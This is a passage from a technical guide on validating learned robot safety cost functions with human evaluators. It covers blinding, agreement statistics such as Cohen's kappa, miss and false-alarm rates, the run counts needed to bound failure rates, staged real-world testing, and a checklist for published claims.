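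The view shown to evaluators also matters. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) asked three people with a background in automotive engineering to review moments when a simulated emergency-braking system would have braked. They saw mainly replays from above, with each road user drawn as a box. They were told to flag overlapping boxes, which appeared in 38 of the events. Each person flagged between 50% and 97% of these events, and all three missed the same one, so even trained people can overlook something this concrete. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave its 153 participants both the robot's camera images and a map of the scene from above, which is a sensible default.

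Evaluators should not know which method produced a clip, what the learned cost predicted or how anyone else answered. Betschinske and Peters asked their engineers whether each braking event was justified, then showed them an automatic rule's answer. The average difference between the engineers' answers and the rule's then fell from 0.31 to 0.24 points on a five-point scale. It is unclear from the data whether the rule convinced the engineers or merely influenced their answers, so validation should use the answers evaluators give before seeing the rule's.

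Evaluators should see about one clip in ten twice, well apart and without being told, to show how often they contradict themselves. This measured error rate can then replace the assumed rates in scripted noise tests. Randomizing the order keeps tiredness from counting against whichever method comes last. Sessions also have to be short, since Stratton and colleagues found in early trials that people tired after five rounds of about three and a half minutes each.

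Participants should give informed consent, and an ethics board should review the plan, even if the study only shows videos, since footage of near misses can be upsetting. Shiba and colleagues relied on their company's privacy and safety teams instead of an ethics board. Such internal review is a weaker safeguard when the participants are employees, who may find it hard to refuse.

The table compares recent study designs, including an online study from *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) and the study Diehl and colleagues used to test their model of how competent a robot seems.

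| Study | People | What each person judged | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diehl and colleagues | 80 | 20 short videos, for the robot's competence | online |
| Munje and colleagues | 153 | several 2.5-second scenes, for positions and interactions | online |
| Cohen and colleagues | 210 | ten clips of about 10 seconds, for the robot's next move and their trust in it | online |
| Coroiu and colleagues | 44 | one session of up to 15 minutes, for the distance the robot kept | virtual reality |
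| Shiba and colleagues | 42 | nine encounters in a mock-up hallway, for safety, smoothness and politeness | in person |
| Stratton and colleagues | 80 | five rounds of shared work, for discomfort and workload | in person |

None of these studies trained a safety cost on participants' answers, but a team could borrow their methods cheaply. Diehl and colleagues paid each participant $3 for about 15 minutes. At that rate, 80 people rating 20 clips each would cost $240 before fees and supply 1,600 ratings, enough for five people to judge each of 320 clips.

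### Do the evaluators agree?

Suppose two evaluators label the same 100 clips.

| | Second evaluator: unsafe | Second evaluator: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator: unsafe | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| First evaluator: safe | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 85 clips, so their raw agreement is 0.85. Some of that would happen by luck, because both say "safe" most of the time. If they answered independently at the same rates, they would both say "unsafe" on $0.25 \times 0.20 = 5\%$ of clips and both say "safe" on $0.75 \times 0.80 = 60\%$, for an expected agreement of 0.65. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

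$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.57 ,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

With 100 clips, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.37 to 0.77, so the true figure could be poor or quite good. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, shows the effect of sample size. Two experts independently labelled 198 of the agents' outputs, and the interval for kappa was 0.69 to 0.85, compared with 0.57 to 0.91 for the 40 borderline cases alone. The experts could flag a case as ambiguous, and a third expert then settled the doubtful ones. The study rightly calculated agreement before that step, because settling disagreements first would have hidden them.

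Kappa can mislead when unsafe clips are rare. Suppose two evaluators both call 96 of 100 clips safe, and each calls a different two of the remaining four unsafe. They agree on 96% of the clips, but kappa is about −0.02 because they never agree that a clip is unsafe. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through similar cases. Betschinske and Peters found one using Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works for more than two people and for graded answers. When asked whether the automatic rule was right, all three engineers gave the same answer for 76% of events, but alpha was only 0.12. Nearly all the answers were "strongly agree", so many would be expected to match by chance.

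On the engineers' other questions, such as whether the situation was critical, alpha was between 0.64 and 0.71. Betschinske and Peters regard values from 0.67 to 0.80 as acceptable and higher ones as strong. So even three people with the same training reached only borderline agreement when judging emergency braking.

It helps to report agreement on each label separately. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives the formulas. Write $a$ for the clips both evaluators call unsafe, $d$ for those both call safe, and $b$ and $c$ for the two kinds of split. Then

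$$\text{agreement on unsafe} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}, \qquad \text{agreement on safe} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c} .$$

In the first example, agreement is 67% on "unsafe" and 90% on "safe". The lower figure is the important one here because it means that a third of the evaluators' "unsafe" labels were not matched by the other evaluator. In the paper's own data, examiners deciding whether animals should breed reached 94% agreement on "yes" but only 22% on "no".

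When evaluators often disagree, researchers should watch the disputed clips before collecting more labels. If evaluators understood the instructions differently, clearer instructions will help. If bystanders consistently reject what operators accept, researchers need to learn a separate cost function for each group or decide whose judgement counts.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

Kappa weights both kinds of disagreement equally, which makes it a poor measure of a safety cost. If the first set of labels for the same 100 clips is correct and the second is the learned cost's predictions, the cost misses 10 of 25 unsafe clips (40%) and raises false alarms on 5 of 75 safe ones (7%). If the two sets are swapped, the cost misses 5 of 20 unsafe clips (25%) and raises false alarms on 10 of 80 safe ones (12.5%). Accuracy is 85% and kappa is 0.57 in both cases, but most people would rather be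 near a robot trained on the cost in the second case, because a false alarm slows the robot while a missed hazard can injure someone.

The precision of the estimated miss rate depends on the number of unsafe clips in the test, regardless of how many safe clips it includes. A cost function that catches all 15 unsafe clips in a test could still miss 18% of unsafe clips in the long run. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, researchers need to test it on 59 unsafe clips and find no misses. If one clip in a hundred is unsafe, a random sample would need about 5,900 clips to include that many, so in practice researchers have to add known hazards from simulation or incident archives.

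Adding hazards to a test can make human evaluators look better at spotting them than they are. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, report that people who watch road videos tend to miss hazards when they are rare, even when the hazards are highly dangerous. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners also tend to miss rare targets, and that most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success. Someone who catches 95% of hazards in a test where half the clips are dangerous may catch a much smaller share while watching an ordinary day's driving. Evaluators' miss rate is therefore worth measuring in a long session with only a few known hazards.

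The rule for combining evaluators' answers also affects the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. Suppose three evaluators each miss 30% of hazards and wrongly flag 5% of safe clips, and their errors are independent.

| Label a clip unsafe when | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| one evaluator, working alone, says so | 30% | 5% |
| at least two of three say so | 22% | 0.7% |
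| any of three says so | 3% | 14% |

Majority voting, the usual choice, mostly removes false alarms. For safety, it makes more sense to review a clip again if even one evaluator flags it. Real evaluators do worse than the last row indicates because they tend to miss the same things, as the engineers did with the overlapping boxes.

### Does the learned cost predict new judgements?

To test a learned cost, researchers have to turn its numbers into verdicts. The labelling rules of RLSF and PbCRL already include a cutoff, and for TraCeS the natural cutoff is a 50% chance that the run is acceptable. Researchers should fix the cutoff before they see the test labels. With TraCeS, they can also check whether the probabilities are accurate. For example, new evaluators should accept about 80% of the runs that it gives an 80% chance of being acceptable. This check is important because the TraCeS constraint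 uses the probabilities as well as the verdicts.

The test labels should come from people who didn't label the training data. If the same person labels both sets, a cost function can score well by fitting that person's habits. Diehl and colleagues avoided this by training their model on every person but one and predicting the ratings of the person left out, repeating this for each person. The model predicted ratings of the robot's competence correctly 84% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between people, so it was much more accurate for some people than for others.

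The test clips should be new too. Holding out ten clips from a drive is not enough if the rest of that drive is in the training set. Many of the clips should come from the finished policy, because older clips test the cost function in situations the policy no longer encounters.

Disagreement among human evaluators limits how well any cost function can match their judgments. In Munje and colleagues' study, at least five people answered each question about how a robot and nearby pedestrians were moving. On average, one person's answer matched another's 60% of the time. The most popular answer to each question matched 74% of individual answers, which is the highest score possible for a model that gives one answer per question. A score of 70% is therefore close to the maximum on this data, but would be poor on questions that everyone answers alike.

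A simple set of hand-written rules based on the pedestrians' positions scored 64% in that study, more than the average person. The questions were not about safety, but researchers should still compare a learned cost with the best formula that an engineer can write in an afternoon. If a neural network only matches that formula, the labelling was not worth the effort.

### How many runs does it take?

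Suppose a policy has a true failure rate of $p$ per run. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. A failure rate is ruled out at 95% confidence if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate that remains possible satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
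|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Each method got 30 runs in the TraCeS study. Even if all 30 succeeded, the true failure rate could therefore still be nearly 1 in 10. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs without a failure, or about 250 hours of driving if each run is a five-minute delivery. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 runs. Even 1 in 1,000 is not very safe, because a fleet of 100 robots each making 50 deliveries a day would fail about five times a day.

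Comparing two policies can take hundreds of runs. Researchers would need about 130 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 67% and 50%, the rates for TraCeS and RLSF. They would need about 430 of each for the same chance of detecting a drop in failures from 10% to 5%.

These figures assume independent runs, but real runs are rarely independent. A thousand trips along the same corridor on the same afternoon provide little evidence about how a robot will behave on a wet floor or in a crowded lobby. Runs of a single trained policy also provide little evidence about the training method, because the next policy it produces may behave differently. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* handled this well by fitting a separate reward function to each participant's ratings and repeating the whole training process five times. The repetition made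 random variation in training less likely to be mistaken for a difference between participants.

The calculation also assumes that evaluators notice every failure. If they miss 30% of unsafe runs, ruling out a true rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,300 runs without a reported failure instead of 3,000. Retraining the policy resets the count to zero, since the earlier runs tested a different policy.

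### Why approval of videos is not enough

Even if evaluators approve every one of a few hundred clips, the sample is too small to show that rare accidents are rare enough. Approval is also only loosely related to danger, because perceived safety can differ from objective safety, as earlier sections described, and the gap is wider when people judge from video.

In the study by Cohen and colleagues, people watched a four-legged robot and predicted which of six actions it would take next. When the robot gave no signal, they were right about 14% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing. They still rated their trust in the robot to move safely around people at about 4.5 out of 7. When the robot displayed its intention in words, accuracy rose to about 88%, but trust rose only slightly, and the differences in trust were not statistically significant.

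An average rating can also hide a serious fault. Diehl and colleagues used their model, which does not account for walls, to suggest better movements for robots that had seemed incompetent. In the first half of their study, the average rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59 out of 5. But in one of the 20 scenarios across the whole study, the suggested movement sent the robot towards a wall instead of around it. This is a minor fault in a study of perceived competence, but it would be the main finding of a safety test.

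The people in those edited videos also walked exactly as they had in the original recordings, whatever the robot did. In a real corridor, they might have stepped aside or walked into the robot's path, and no recording made with a different robot policy can show these reactions. Stratton and colleagues found that in a tight space, people often failed to cooperate with a robot that was trying to cooperate with them, which made it perform worse.

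The choice of footage matters more than the amount. Betschinske and Peters ran their simulated braking system on nearly 36,000 km of recorded motorway driving, and it never braked. On 602 km of driving at intersections, it produced 169 events for the engineers to judge. Reporting only the motorway distance would give no information about how the system behaves in an emergency, however large the figure.

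### Staged tests on real machines

Testing on real machines adds conditions the simulator leaves out, such as worn brakes, dirty sensors, delays between sensing and acting, and people who react to the robot. A developer can introduce these a few at a time and use the results of each stage to decide what protection the next stage needs.

| Stage | What it adds | What prevents harm |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with deliberately added hazards | thousands of runs, including crashes | nobody is present |
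| Silent running, where the policy proposes actions but a person drives | real sensors, weather and traffic | the policy controls nothing |
| Closed site with dummies and soft obstacles | real braking, grip and delays | no people in the robot's path |
| Mock-up with volunteers | human reactions | low speed, an operator with a stop button |
| Limited service | ordinary users, long periods, odd events | supervision, a restricted area, an independent safety stop |

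Shiba and colleagues followed part of this sequence. They first ran a Wizard of Oz pilot, in which a person stands in for the robot's software, to try out ways of moving before building the software. They then tested the finished software in a mock-up hallway, while an operator in the same room watched the robot throughout. They planned to put it into service in Woven City, a test town that Toyota has built in Japan, only after that test. At blind corners in the mock-up, many participants barely noticed the differences between behaviours that the researchers had carefully designed, which a video might not have revealed.

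Silent running is useful for validating a learned cost function because it finds disagreements with the human driver without putting anyone at risk. Whenever the policy proposes an action the driver doesn't take, or the cost function rates the driver's behavior as unsafe, the program can save that moment for evaluators. Silent running can't show what would have happened next if the policy had been in control, so it doesn't replace testing at a closed site.

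Before each stage, the team needs to decide how many failures will send the policy back. The sample-size table helps set this number. A team that moves on after 30 perfect runs has to assume that the robot may still fail in one run out of ten, so the operator, the speed limit and the stop button must be adequate for that failure rate. The team needs much stronger evidence before removing the operator.

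Tests on real machines should pair evaluators' verdicts with objective measurements, such as contacts, the smallest distance to a person, time to collision and the number of operator interventions. Coroiu and colleagues recorded time to collision in the five seconds before each piece of feedback, which let them check whether people objected when the robot was actually on course to hit something. If evaluators approve while near misses increase, testers should use the measurements to decide whether to continue.

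Betschinske and Peters argue that simulation and proving grounds can't capture the full complexity of traffic, so tests on public roads remain essential for finding unknown causes of unnecessary braking. Even careful testing of a policy trained on a learned cost will also miss some situations, so monitoring has to continue after the robot enters service.

### A checklist for published claims

1. Who supplied the labels, people or a script?
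2. How many separate answers did the evaluators give, and not just how many trajectories did they label?
3. What exactly did the question ask, and could the evaluators see the hazard from the view they had?
4. Did several people judge the same clips? Look for agreement on the "unsafe" label, with a confidence interval, from before anyone settled the disputes.
5. Did different people supply the training and test labels, and did the test evaluators know which method they were judging?
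6. Does the paper report missed hazards and false alarms separately, and how many truly unsafe clips did the test contain?
7. Did the policy still do its job? *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* gave failed attempts their own label, so that an agent got no credit for safety merely because it had failed to act.
8. How many independent runs support the safety figure, and from how many separately trained policies? Divide 3 by the number of runs to find the failure rate that a perfect record still allows.
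9. Did the tests include the dangerous situations, or only many hours of easy ones?
10. Has the policy controlled a real machine near people, and what would have stopped it if the learned cost had been wrong?
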